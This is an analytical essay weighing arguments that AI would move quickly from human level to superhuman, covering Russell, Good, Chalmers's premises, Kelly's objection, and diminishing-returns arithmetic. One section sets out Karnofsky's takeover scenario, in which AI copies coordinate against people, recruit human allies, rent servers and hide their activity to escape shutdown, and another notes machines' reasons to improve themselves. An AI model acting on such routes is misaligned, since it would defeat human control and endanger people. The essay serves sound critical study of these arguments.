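Russell begins on page 93 by defining a general-purpose intelligent system as one that can, "by assumption", do what any human can do. His example is the search engine, which took people decades of mathematics, programming and experiment. If nobody had invented search engines yet, he argues, you could ask a superintelligent AI system for one and get it. He says the same of any other invention within human reach.

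A machine that can do what people can do could repeat the original inventors' work. But a single copy working at a human pace would take longer than they did, because they divided the work among many people. To deliver at once, as it does in the example, the machine must also be extremely fast, which the definition does not require. Russell first calls the machine "general-purpose", but by the middle of the example he calls it "superintelligent".

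On page 94, Russell again says that the machine is "by assumption" more capable than an individual human. He then considers tasks that a group of n people can do but no individual can, such as putting an astronaut on the Moon, sequencing the human genome or running a large country. He proposes making n copies of the program and connecting them with the same flows of information and control as the n people. He argues that the copies can do whatever the people can, and do it better, "because each of its n components is superhuman".

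Between these two pages, Russell moves from a machine that can do what a person can do to one that can do more, and he gives no argument for the change. How much this matters depends on what "any human" means. If the machine can do what every human can do, it matches the best person in each field and so has a wider range of abilities than any individual. The second assumption then follows from the first, but "superhuman" means only having that wider range.

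If "any human" means an ordinary human, the second assumption doesn't follow, and the argument about copies has a problem too. The people who put an astronaut on the Moon included specialists in rocketry, computing and medicine. The same number of copies of one ordinary person could not have done it, unless the copies could learn those specialities.

If each copy only equals the best person in each field, n copies can still match n people, given enough computers. Russell's stated reason for expecting them to do better would no longer apply, but he has another that doesn't require superhuman components. People in a group keep what they know in separate brains and spend most of their time in meetings to share it, whereas a machine can pool its information. He mentions that scientists discovered penicillin several times and described its curative powers in medical journals before anyone seems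 to have noticed. A group that shared everything it read might have noticed the first time.

Unlike a group of different people, identical copies will also probably overlook the same mistakes, so a thousand copies may check a proof little better than one. Their owner could vary their training or instructions, though it is hard to say how much that would help.

In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell built the result about copies into his definition of general-purpose AI. He describes it as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level wherever "humans (or collections of humans)" can (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2022). A machine that meets this standard can do the work of a whole space agency, so it would need little if any further improvement to exceed every individual. The difficulty is then whether anyone can build such a machine.

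Russell also doubts that AI will pass through human level at a single moment. On page 76 he says there is no clear threshold, because machines already exceed people in some areas and those areas will broaden. He expects superhuman systems for tasks such as biomedical research and corporate planning well before a completely general one. Like Grace's point about skills that develop at different rates, this partly answers the charge that he assumes the step from human-level to superhuman AI. But his forecast is about individual fields, so it needs evidence from each one.

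### Reading every book

Russell's most vivid example of scale is reading. A person can read and understand about one book a week, he says on page 94, while a machine could get through all 150 million books ever written in a few hours. If "a few" means five, the comparison works out like this:

- The machine reads 150 million ÷ 5 = 30 million books an hour.
- A week has 168 hours, so a person reads 1/168 of a book an hour.
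- The machine therefore reads as fast as 30 million × 168 people, or about 5 billion.

An endnote gives the technical assumptions behind a similar claim. Russell assumes that reading a page takes 10^11 operations, or about a minute on a laptop, and that a Google processor performs 10^17 operations a second. The processor would then read a million pages a second, or 5,000 books of 200 pages each, the equivalent of about 3 billion people. At this rate, reading all 150 million books would take a little over eight hours.

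This conclusion holds even if the machine reads no better than a person. The machine only needs enough computing power, because it can read most of the books at the same time. For the same reason, the comparison with billions of people is not evidence of how deeply the machine understands what it reads. Russell makes this point on page 74, where he says machines could do what no human can "not because of the depth of understanding but because of its scale". He also dismisses charts that predict superhuman AI from the growth of computing power, because "faster machines just give you the wrong answer more quickly".

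The numbers depend on how much computing it takes to understand a page. If it takes a thousand times as much as Russell assumes, the same processor would need nearly a year to read everything and would be equivalent to 3 million people. The owner could shorten the reading time by buying more processors.

Connecting what the books say is harder to speed up in this way. Five billion people who had each read a different book would know a great deal between them, but nobody would know which two books together solved a problem. There are about 11 million billion pairs among 150 million books. If comparing a pair took as much computing as reading one book, Russell's processor would need about 70,000 years to compare them all. A sensible reader would compare only the promising pairs, but choosing them takes judgement, which faster reading doesn't provide.

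Russell suggests that we may already have enough experimental evidence to devise a cure for cancer and just haven't put it together. If he is right, a machine with the judgement of a good biologist and the time to read everything might find the cure. The machine might fail if the cure depends on an idea no biologist would have, or on experiments nobody has done.

### Sensing, acting and looking ahead

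Russell applies the same reasoning to sensing. The machine could watch the world through satellites and hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras while listening to every radio station and phone call. He estimates that it would take 200,000 people working full time to keep up with what the world prints, 60,000 to follow its broadcasts and about 20 million to listen to its phone calls. He puts the number for satellite images at over 30 million, though he suspects in a note that one million would be enough because most places hardly change from day to day.

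Scaling up action works similarly. A person controls one body, while a machine could control thousands of robots, each building a different house, or run millions of laboratory experiments at once. It could also reach people through billions of phone and computer screens. None of this requires superhuman intelligence, and neither does watching every camera, which a government with enough clerks could in principle do. Acting at this scale does require access, so a machine can operate robots only if someone has built them and either connects them to it or fails to keep it out.

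Looking further ahead requires better thinking as well as more of it. People make long plans out of large steps. Russell estimated that a doctorate takes about a trillion muscle movements, but nobody plans each one. A student plans to take some courses, find a supervisor and write a thesis, and works out the details of each step when the time comes. Russell thought the ability to invent such steps was the most important ability that AI lacked.

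Once a machine had that ability, Russell argues on pages 90 and 92, it could see further into the future than we can, because it would not have our "tiny short-term memory and slow hardware". This is the closest he comes to arguing for the step past human level instead of assuming it. He starts with thinking as good as ours, removes two limits that come from biology, and concludes that the machine would make better decisions. The argument resembles Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds and is stronger than anything on page 94.

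Russell's argument doesn't show how much better the decisions would be. If a planner has ten options at each step and considers every possible sequence, looking one step further takes ten times as much work, so a machine a million times as fast as a person can look only six steps further. If it can narrow the options to two, it can look about twenty steps further. Planning six more muscle movements is worth almost nothing, but planning six more stages of a military campaign could decide a war. Most of the benefit therefore comes from planning in larger steps and ruling out bad options, and extra speed adds to it.

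Russell says that looking further ahead and taking in more information would "lead inevitably" to better real-world decisions. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a long plan is useful only if the planner can predict what each step will lead to. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, a twenty-step plan that depends on all of them has about a 12% chance of going as expected. A machine could revise its plan as it went along, but its opponents could revise theirs too.

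### The limits Russell accepts

Russell warns on page 96 against imagining a machine that knows everything. To predict the future completely, a machine would have to measure the exact state of the world and then simulate that world, including itself and billions of human brains, faster than real time. He considers this implausible. A machine can still predict many things with the right simplifications, just as he can say which lecture room he will be in on a given Tuesday without knowing the position of every atom in his body.

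Experiments also take time. To find out whether a drug cures a cancer in an animal, a scientist has to inject the drug and wait several weeks. Simulating the animal instead would require knowledge of biology that people don't yet have and would need more experiments to get. Russell replies that a machine could run vast numbers of experiments in parallel and combine the results. That helps when the experiments are independent. But if a treatment needs ten six-week trials, each designed from the results of the last, developing it takes at least sixty weeks however many laboratories the machine controls.

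The last limit Russell discusses, on pages 97 and 98, is that machines are not human. Because our brains are alike, we can learn how it feels to hit a thumb with a hammer by imagining it or trying it. A machine has to learn about people from their behaviour and from what scientists have written about them, so Russell expects human-level understanding of people to take longer than most other abilities. His expectation looks less certain than it did in 2019, since language models learn from an enormous record of what people write to one another. But if he is right, it strengthens his case for the step from human-level to superhuman AI, because a machine would already have passed us in most other abilities by the time it understood people as well as we do.

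### Diminishing returns and human ingenuity

Russell returns to the intelligence explosion on pages 142 to 144, where he quotes Good's paragraph on it. He adds that the machine would probably have reason to improve itself, because better hardware and software would help it achieve whatever goals it had. He compares the process to a chemical explosion, in which each reaction releases enough energy to start more than one further reaction. But he grants that improvements might bring diminishing returns, so that the process fades away. He sees no obvious way to prove that an explosion must happen.

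An endnote gives an example. A 16% improvement in intelligence produces a machine that can make an 8% improvement, which produces one that can make a 4% improvement, and so on:

1.16 × 1.08 × 1.04 × 1.02 × … ≈ 1.36

The process never gets more than about 36% above its starting point. The limit depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is nine-tenths of the previous one instead of half, the limit is more than four and a half times the original level. In both cases, a machine that started level with the best human would finish well above them. So diminishing returns of this kind would rule out an explosion but not superhuman AI. (The percentages assume that intelligence has a linear scale, which Russell doubts will ever be strictly true.)

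Russell argues that if diminishing returns stopped a superhuman machine from improving itself, they would stop people even sooner, so people could not create superintelligence either. He says he has never heard a serious argument that creating any given level of machine intelligence is beyond human ingenuity. He concedes that such a limit is logically possible, but he would not bet the future of the human race on it.

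This reply has two premises. The first is that if self-improving machines get stuck at some level, people cannot get past that level either. The second is that people can reach any level given enough time. Together they imply that the machines will not get stuck.

The premise about getting stuck is doubtful. A machine might stop improving because it ran out of chips or data, and people could then build more factories or collect more data. Or it might be a better designer than any one researcher but still achieve less than thousands of researchers working for decades. In these cases people could succeed where the machine had failed, so faith in human ingenuity would not show that machines could keep improving themselves.

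The premise about human ingenuity is more important for the step past human level. In Russell's reply, the machine is already superhuman when it stops improving. His discussion, like Good's paragraph, starts after the machine has passed people, and only human ingenuity could have got it there. That leaves the timing open, because people would have shown enough ingenuity even if they took three hundred years to build a superhuman machine.

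Russell supports his confidence with a story from nuclear physics, which he tells on pages 7 and 8 and returns to on pages 77 and 150. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell says the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day.

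"Essentially solved" overstates Szilard's progress. He had worked out how a chain reaction could release energy, but he did not know of an element that would sustain one. In late 1938, scientists discovered that uranium atoms could split, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after his walk.

The story is a good reason to distrust experts who say that something is impossible, but a much weaker reason to expect success, because Russell chose a case in which the doubters were wrong. Experts have also said that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine, and so far they have been right. Russell's own book includes predictions that relied on human ingenuity and failed. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, expected the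 problem of AI to be substantially solved within a generation.

The physicists of 1933 also had the advantage of knowing that atomic nuclei held an immense amount of energy. They lacked only a way to release it. Researchers who want to build human-level AI are in a similar position, since human brains show that such intelligence can exist, but nobody has an example of intelligence far above ours. Russell offers a partial substitute on page 147, where he says that physics allows computers billions of times more powerful than a brain, but that a powerful computer with poor software only gives wrong answers faster.

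The story is a good argument for preparing early. If experts could be so wrong about atomic energy, it would be reckless to do nothing because some experts say superhuman AI is impossible. But it is only one example, and to conclude that superhuman AI will follow human-level AI, we would need to know how often such problems remain unsolved. Russell also doesn't claim that a sudden breakthrough is likely. In 2019 he was fairly confident that there was some breathing space, because AI needed several major breakthroughs rather than one.

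### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

The worry about control may not require a machine that is smarter than any person. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI could overpower humanity even if no system were much more capable than a human. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines that developers in about 2036 train an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing than running it. He adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra: 10^30 operations to train the system, and 10^14 operations a second to run one copy. Then

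10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

So the computing that produced the first copy could run around 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to fit more copies onto each one. Karnofsky called this a "population explosion" in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

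The number of copies depends on how much computing it takes to train the system compared with running a copy. If a copy took a hundred times as much computing to run, there would be about 3 million copies. Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, but he says that using the central estimates throughout would give an even larger population.

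Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that developers could use the hardware that trained a powerful model to run millions of instances of it, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. A million instances would do as much work as 10 million to 100 million people, if making a worker ten times faster is as useful as having ten times as many workers. He adds that the physical world might respond too slowly for the instances to use all that speed.

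In this essay, Karnofsky assumes, without arguing for it, that AIs would coordinate against people, and asks whether they could win. He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the AIs could recruit human allies, rent servers through them and hide what they were doing. Once they had a safe base, they could develop weapons. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and says that we would be right to worry about such people.

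*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described non-specialist, questions whether hundreds of millions of radically new workers who appeared within about a year would be very useful outside certain sectors, and whether people would know how to manage them. This is also a fair objection to Russell's argument about copies. He proposes to connect the copies the same way as the people they replace, but no organisation has ever had 300 million staff, so there is no arrangement to imitate. Whole economies do coordinate that many people, but through prices and laws that took a long time to develop. The copies might organise themselves, since by assumption they are as good at management as people, but they would also need time to learn what worked.

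According to the same reply, an AI takeover is still plausible because the danger doesn't depend on such large numbers. Karnofsky similarly argues that even if people ran only a few copies, a single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself, earn money and rent more computers.

The most important assumption in his argument is that AIs would side with one another. Critics object that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs shared goals that differed from ours and were willing to cooperate. That is true, but whether they would cooperate depends on what they want, which we can't infer from their intelligence alone. If half of them helped people resist the other half, the comparison of numbers would be very different.

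His argument therefore supports a different step from Bostrom's 1998 paper. If human-level AI is cheap to copy, the copies together could fairly soon rival humanity as a whole, even if no copy is better than the best person at any task.

### What Russell said in 2026

Russell still moves quickly from human-level to superhuman AI. In January 2026 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that AGI means systems at least equal to humans in every dimension. His gut feeling was that the necessary breakthroughs had about a 25% chance of arriving before the AI investment bubble burst. If they did arrive, he said, we would have AGI systems with more power than humans and no solution for controlling them. His 25% estimate is for reaching human-level AI in that time, and he gave no separate probability for the step from there to superhuman AI.

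One of his examples suggests why he sees so little distance between human-level and superhuman AI. He predicted that shareholders would eventually want to replace chief executives with AI, because it would be more rational and know more. It would read every news feed in the world, answer a thousand emails in its first three seconds and manage hundreds of activities at once. Apart from greater rationality, these are the advantages of scale that he described in 2019. A machine with these advantages and the judgement of a good chief executive would probably do the job better than any human, even if every idea it had was one that a human could have had.

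In May 2026 Russell testified as an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against the leaders of OpenAI. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Russell's testimony that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead over everyone else. A lead in AI can keep growing only if the leader's systems keep improving after they reach human level. Recursive self-improvement would be one cause, but profits could have the same effect by paying for more chips and researchers.

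## Chalmers's version, with the step as a stated premise

Russell mostly takes the step past human level for granted. Chalmers makes it a numbered premise and argues for it. His 2010 paper divides the case for superintelligence into three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. The equivalence premise: within centuries there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
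2. The extension premise: if there is AI, then within decades there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. The amplification premise: if there is AI+, then within decades there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The extension premise is the step past human level. That step may be large, because the first AI could be only as intelligent as an average person, while its successors have to surpass the most intelligent person.

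Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The extension and amplification premises both begin with "if", so neither depends on these dates.

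Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A scathing account of one of Chalmers's talks, carried by the think tank IEET, objected that this turns the argument into the claim that something is true unless something proves it false. But the paper counts something as a defeater only if it stops people or machines from using an ability to create intelligent systems, as a war or a ban might. If they never had the ability, the argument has failed. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, since people might decide not to build AI+, and AI+ systems might decide not to build their successors.

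### Extendible methods

The argument for the extension premise starts from ordinary experience with computers, where every new product is soon obsolete. It runs:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.

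An extendible method is one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". Biological reproduction is the standard way of making a human-level intelligence, but Chalmers doesn't think it obviously qualifies, because a better way of conceiving children would not make them geniuses. Brain emulation on its own doesn't clearly qualify either. Once an emulation behaves like the original brain, making it more accurate only brings its behavior closer to the original's.

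Bostrom, by contrast, expects emulations to be easier to improve than to create. They disagree partly because Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence. Chalmers accepts that emulated brains on fast hardware, or in large clusters, could help researchers find another route to AI+, and that researchers might also learn to modify the emulations.

Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more promising because each leaves the builders something to change. Programmers can revise the code, and almost every program written so far could be improved. The builders of a learning system can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. People who evolve a population of AIs can change how they select the survivors, or run the process for longer. Chalmers's argument requires AI to come from one of these methods, or from another method that soon leads to one of them.

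Chalmers says that lines 2 and 3 follow immediately from the definition of "extendible", which leaves only line 1 in question. But line 3 follows only if "extendible" means that the method can be improved enough to produce AI+. Suppose the first AI is as intelligent as an average person, and longer training makes it as intelligent as a good graduate student. The method was extendible as defined, because its builders improved it and got a more intelligent system, but they haven't got AI+.

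The definition could instead require that people can easily improve the method until its products surpass the most intelligent human. Line 3 is then true by definition, but line 1 becomes almost the whole extension premise, and the evidence for it seems weak. Even if almost all programs can be improved, it doesn't follow that they can be improved by much. The next version of a route planner, for example, may save drivers only a few more seconds.

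Chalmers came close to this issue in 2012, in his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the step from AI to AI+ doesn't need unlimited extendibility and that "small finite extendibility is enough". This answers McDermott well, but how small the extension can be depends on how wide the human range is and where the first AI falls within it. If the first AI is nearly as good as the best human, a slight improvement is enough. If it is only average, Chalmers needs something like Good's claim that the human range is narrow, which he doesn't argue for.

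He could make a better argument. Builders would probably raise a learning system to human level through many lower levels, by repeatedly improving the method. By the time the system matched an average person, they would have a long record of extending it. Something new would have to stop them between the average person and the best one. That could happen, for example if the method worked by imitating people and there was nobody better to imitate, but it would need an explanation.

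In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh disputes the claim about machine learning. He asks why people should be able to improve the learning algorithm soon after it produces AI. He says that progress on such algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy, and that their performance on a task often stops improving no matter how much people tune them. The objection is serious because it describes how a method could produce AI and then stall.

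Walsh also argues that Chalmers confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. A program that gets better at recognising speech does not also get better at designing learning algorithms. The distinction matters for a machine that improves itself, but in the sentence Walsh quotes, the people who built the AI improve the algorithm. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh by pointing to the assumption behind Chalmers's amplification premise. That reply does not help with the extension premise either.

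Walsh's account of deep learning gives Chalmers some support. He wrote that recent advances in speech and vision had come largely from larger data sets and deeper networks, which is one way to extend a learning process without a new algorithm. He added that deep learning had not improved itself, a claim that is no longer quite right. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists early cases of AI helping to build AI, including a more efficient way to multiply matrices and code for new AI systems. Although Walsh rejects runaway growth, in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

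### Limits at human level

Chalmers names two ways to resist the extension premise. Humans might be at a limit of possible intelligence, or at least on a local peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. Alternatively, better minds might be possible, but our ability to build them might stop exactly at human level. He finds neither very plausible.

Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an absolute limit on intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, who also commented on the paper, thought its conclusion too weak to be interesting, partly because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ but not for AI++. Extrapolating test scores over three centuries is speculative, but if the trend did continue, people themselves would show that today's best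 minds are not at a limit.

The possibility that we are on a local peak is harder to dismiss. Evolution mostly works through small changes, so we should expect it to leave species on local peaks, and it would be no coincidence if we were on one. Chalmers replies that minds can differ in so many ways that there are probably many paths upward, and that designers can also jump to a promising design some distance away. The claim about many paths is only a guess. Even if it is wrong, the peak would be a peak for brains, which have to grow from an embryo and run on food, and there is no obvious reason a computer program would be stuck on it too.

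Anyone who claims that we could build AI at human level but not beyond it needs to explain why. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander offered one possible reason when he argued that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a route quite different from human intelligence, so people using these methods wouldn't need to understand their own minds first.

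*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a mathematical version of this limit. It compares machines by the infinite numbers, called computable ordinals, that they know about. On this measure, a machine must be more intelligent than any machine it designs, if it knows the new machine's code and knows that the new machine's mathematical beliefs are true. That would rule out an intelligence explosion by single designers, though perhaps not by designers who collaborate. But people who train a learning system usually have no guarantee that what it believes is true, so the result doesn't apply to them.

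The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers pointed out that if human minds belong to the ordinary class, so do the minds of mice and apes, and a machine in that class could be far more intelligent than Einstein.

None of these theoretical limits looks like a good reason to expect AI to stop at human level. A practical limit is more plausible. The builders might run out of money, chips or ideas after AI matches the average person but before it matches the best people, and Chalmers's argument does little to rule that out.

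### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise applies once AI+ exists. Chalmers writes AI₁ for the first AI+, AI₀ for its creator, and δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He argues that AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, that AI₂ can do the same, and so on until one of them is AI++.

Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for enough generations, perhaps a hundred.

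He suggests treating δ as a ratio and counting, say, a hundred times human intelligence as AI++. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after n generations intelligence is 1.1^n times its starting level. Since 1.1^48 is about 97 and 1.1^49 is about 107, the hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Chalmers contrasts this with diminishing returns, where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on:

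1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

This series levels off about 21% above its starting value. The last column of the table shows an intermediate case, where the gain in generation n is 10% divided by n.

| Generation | 10% each time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.21 | 1.42 |
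| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

The series in the last column never levels off, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about 60 billion billion to grow a hundredfold. The amplification premise therefore requires much more than growth that has no upper limit.

Every column ends above where it started. If the series starts from AI+, people are already behind, and diminishing returns only limit how far behind they fall. The extension premise is more vulnerable to diminishing returns because it may start from the level of an average person. If the most intelligent human is more than 21% above average on the relevant scale, machines whose gains halve each time will level off before reaching AI+. In Russell's similar example, the machine surpassed everyone despite shrinking gains because it started level with the best human.

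Whether 49 generations fit into "decades" depends on how long each one takes. At six months each they take about 25 years, and at ten years each they take 490. Ord notes that feedback loops in AI research take seconds for redesigning the software around a model, months for better training methods, and decades for a new way of making chips. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring these times close to zero.

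Chalmers mentions a more extreme possibility, in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator and also twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many generations would fit into four years. The 49th would take about a fifth of a microsecond. Chalmers says that the laws of physics would eventually stop the process, though it might go far beyond human capacity first.

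The percentages also depend on the scale, as in Bostrom's equation. Chalmers grants that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. This doesn't help enough, because few people have an intuition about what "10% more intelligent" means for a machine.

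McDermott objected that a series of increases will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to be at least δ, so a shrinking series is not an example of the process he describes. This is correct but, as Chalmers acknowledges, it leaves open whether that process would ever happen. He adds that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since his argument may depend largely on it.

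Chalmers also argues that even if AI+ used algorithms close to the best possible, greater speed and numbers might produce something close to AI++. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. It would have to work more than 150 million times as fast as they did. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

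This is hard to reconcile with his rule that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers agrees with him that the boundary is not easy to draw. Which kind of explosion produced such a being would hardly matter to people trying to control it. Chalmers adds that McDermott allows for hundreds of AI+ systems, so one of his firmest critics seems to accept that machines could exceed the most intelligent human.

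### The Turing example

Chalmers offers one piece of historical evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, but it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. He concludes that a 10% gain in ability could well lead to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation.

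Thorstad objects that the example is a single observation and that it comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He grants that design ability produced large gains then, but denies that it would keep doing so through a long process of self-improvement, and one observation can't show that it would.

Thorstad also objects that the example shifts from intelligence to design ability. According to the thesis, more intelligent systems are better designers, but Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing intelligent systems. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.

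Both criticisms seem right. Most average people have also never tried to design a computer, so the comparison reflects differences in training and interest as well as ability. Without the example, Chalmers has little evidence for the proportionality thesis beyond its intuitive appeal. The extension premise is unaffected, because it doesn't rely on the thesis.

### The argument without "intelligence"

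Some people doubt that there is any single property called intelligence, so Chalmers restates the argument using two capacities, G and H, instead. G is self-amplifying, which means that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. H is a capacity we care about that rises along with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

To make this precise, he writes G′(x) for the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying relative to us if two conditions hold:

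- G′(us) > G(us)
- G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b), for any systems a and b in the chain that starts with us, where a has more G than b.

Suppose our own level of G is 1 and we can create a machine with a level of 1.1. That machine has 10% more G than we do, so it can create a system at least 10% better than the best we can create, with a level of at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. That system can create one with a level of at least 1.331, and so on.

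The step past human level is now the inequality G′(us) > G(us), meaning that we can create something with more G than we have. Chalmers has again put this step into a definition, this time of "self-amplifying". The inequality is easier to believe about one skill, such as programming, than about intelligence as a whole.

The inequality also depends on who counts as "us". If G(us) is the ability of the best programmer, a machine slightly better than that person satisfies it. But thousands of people may have worked on that machine, and a single copy of it might design a worse successor than they could. The chain would then break at its second link, unless the machine's owners could run enough copies to replace the whole workforce.

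The link from G to H can be much looser. Chalmers only requires that a high enough level of G will produce any given level of H. In one of his examples, a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows by 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed for a hundredfold increase in G.

Some capacities may have no link to design ability at all. Chalmers finds it more plausible that design ability would bring scientific ability than happiness, and he warns that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. Ord suggests that even with unlimited computing power, a system built by current methods might not do well in areas where nobody has a clear way to score its answers. Computing efficiency could then grow explosively while the system stayed below human level in those areas.

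In his reply, Chalmers includes a challenge to the argument from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. In this challenge, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'".

Chalmers suggests two places where this parody of Good's paragraph might fail. Extending our ordinary methods of training teachers might never produce a superteacher, which corresponds to a failure of the extension premise. And a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially once the pupils approach the limits of the human brain. AI designers can give a system more memory or processors, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. This advantage makes it easier to believe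 that AI designers could build a system better than any human, but it is weaker support for the proportionality thesis, because the tenth round of improvements might still add much less than the first.

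## Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence is not a single scale

Chalmers can restate his argument in terms of the capacities G and H, but most arguments that AI will go past human level depend on intelligence being something a machine can have more of than a person. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that this is a mistake. He says intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

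Kelly objects to charts like Bostrom's, which put a small animal near one end of a line and a genius near the other, as if intelligence were a single quantity like loudness in decibels. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla along such a line. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than we are at most other things. Kelly expects machines to be uneven too, and calls such minds "extra-human". He expects them to exceed us in many dimensions, but no single machine to do everything better, just as two centuries of industry have not produced one machine that beats an average person at every physical task.

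He admits that he could be wrong, and that the chance of a runaway superintelligence is greater than zero. His essay also combines three claims that need different answers:

- No single measure can rank all minds by intelligence.
- A gain in one ability need not bring gains in others.
- Greater intelligence need not bring proportionately greater power.

### Ranking minds without a single measure

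The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument against a single measure in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them to get one score is arbitrary.

Suppose a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 40 at handling objects, while a person scores 30 and 80. If mathematics has a weight of w and handling objects has the rest, the machine comes out ahead when

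90w + 40(1 − w) > 30w + 80(1 − w),

which is true when w is greater than 0.4. Someone who gives mathematics half the weight will call the machine more intelligent, and someone who gives it a third will say the same of the person. Neither has made a mistake.

If the machine's score for handling objects rises to 85, the weights no longer matter, because the machine is ahead on both. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes this reply to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than Felten because they are better at all of these skills. A commenter objected that we know the component skills of baseball much better than those of intelligence. That makes it harder to check whether a machine leads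 on every dimension, but the claim that it does is still meaningful.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also compares a machine with the best humans field by field. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes Bostrom's remark that one could represent a mind's abilities as a surface in many dimensions. Bostrom also says that learning a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would give us no idea what it could do.

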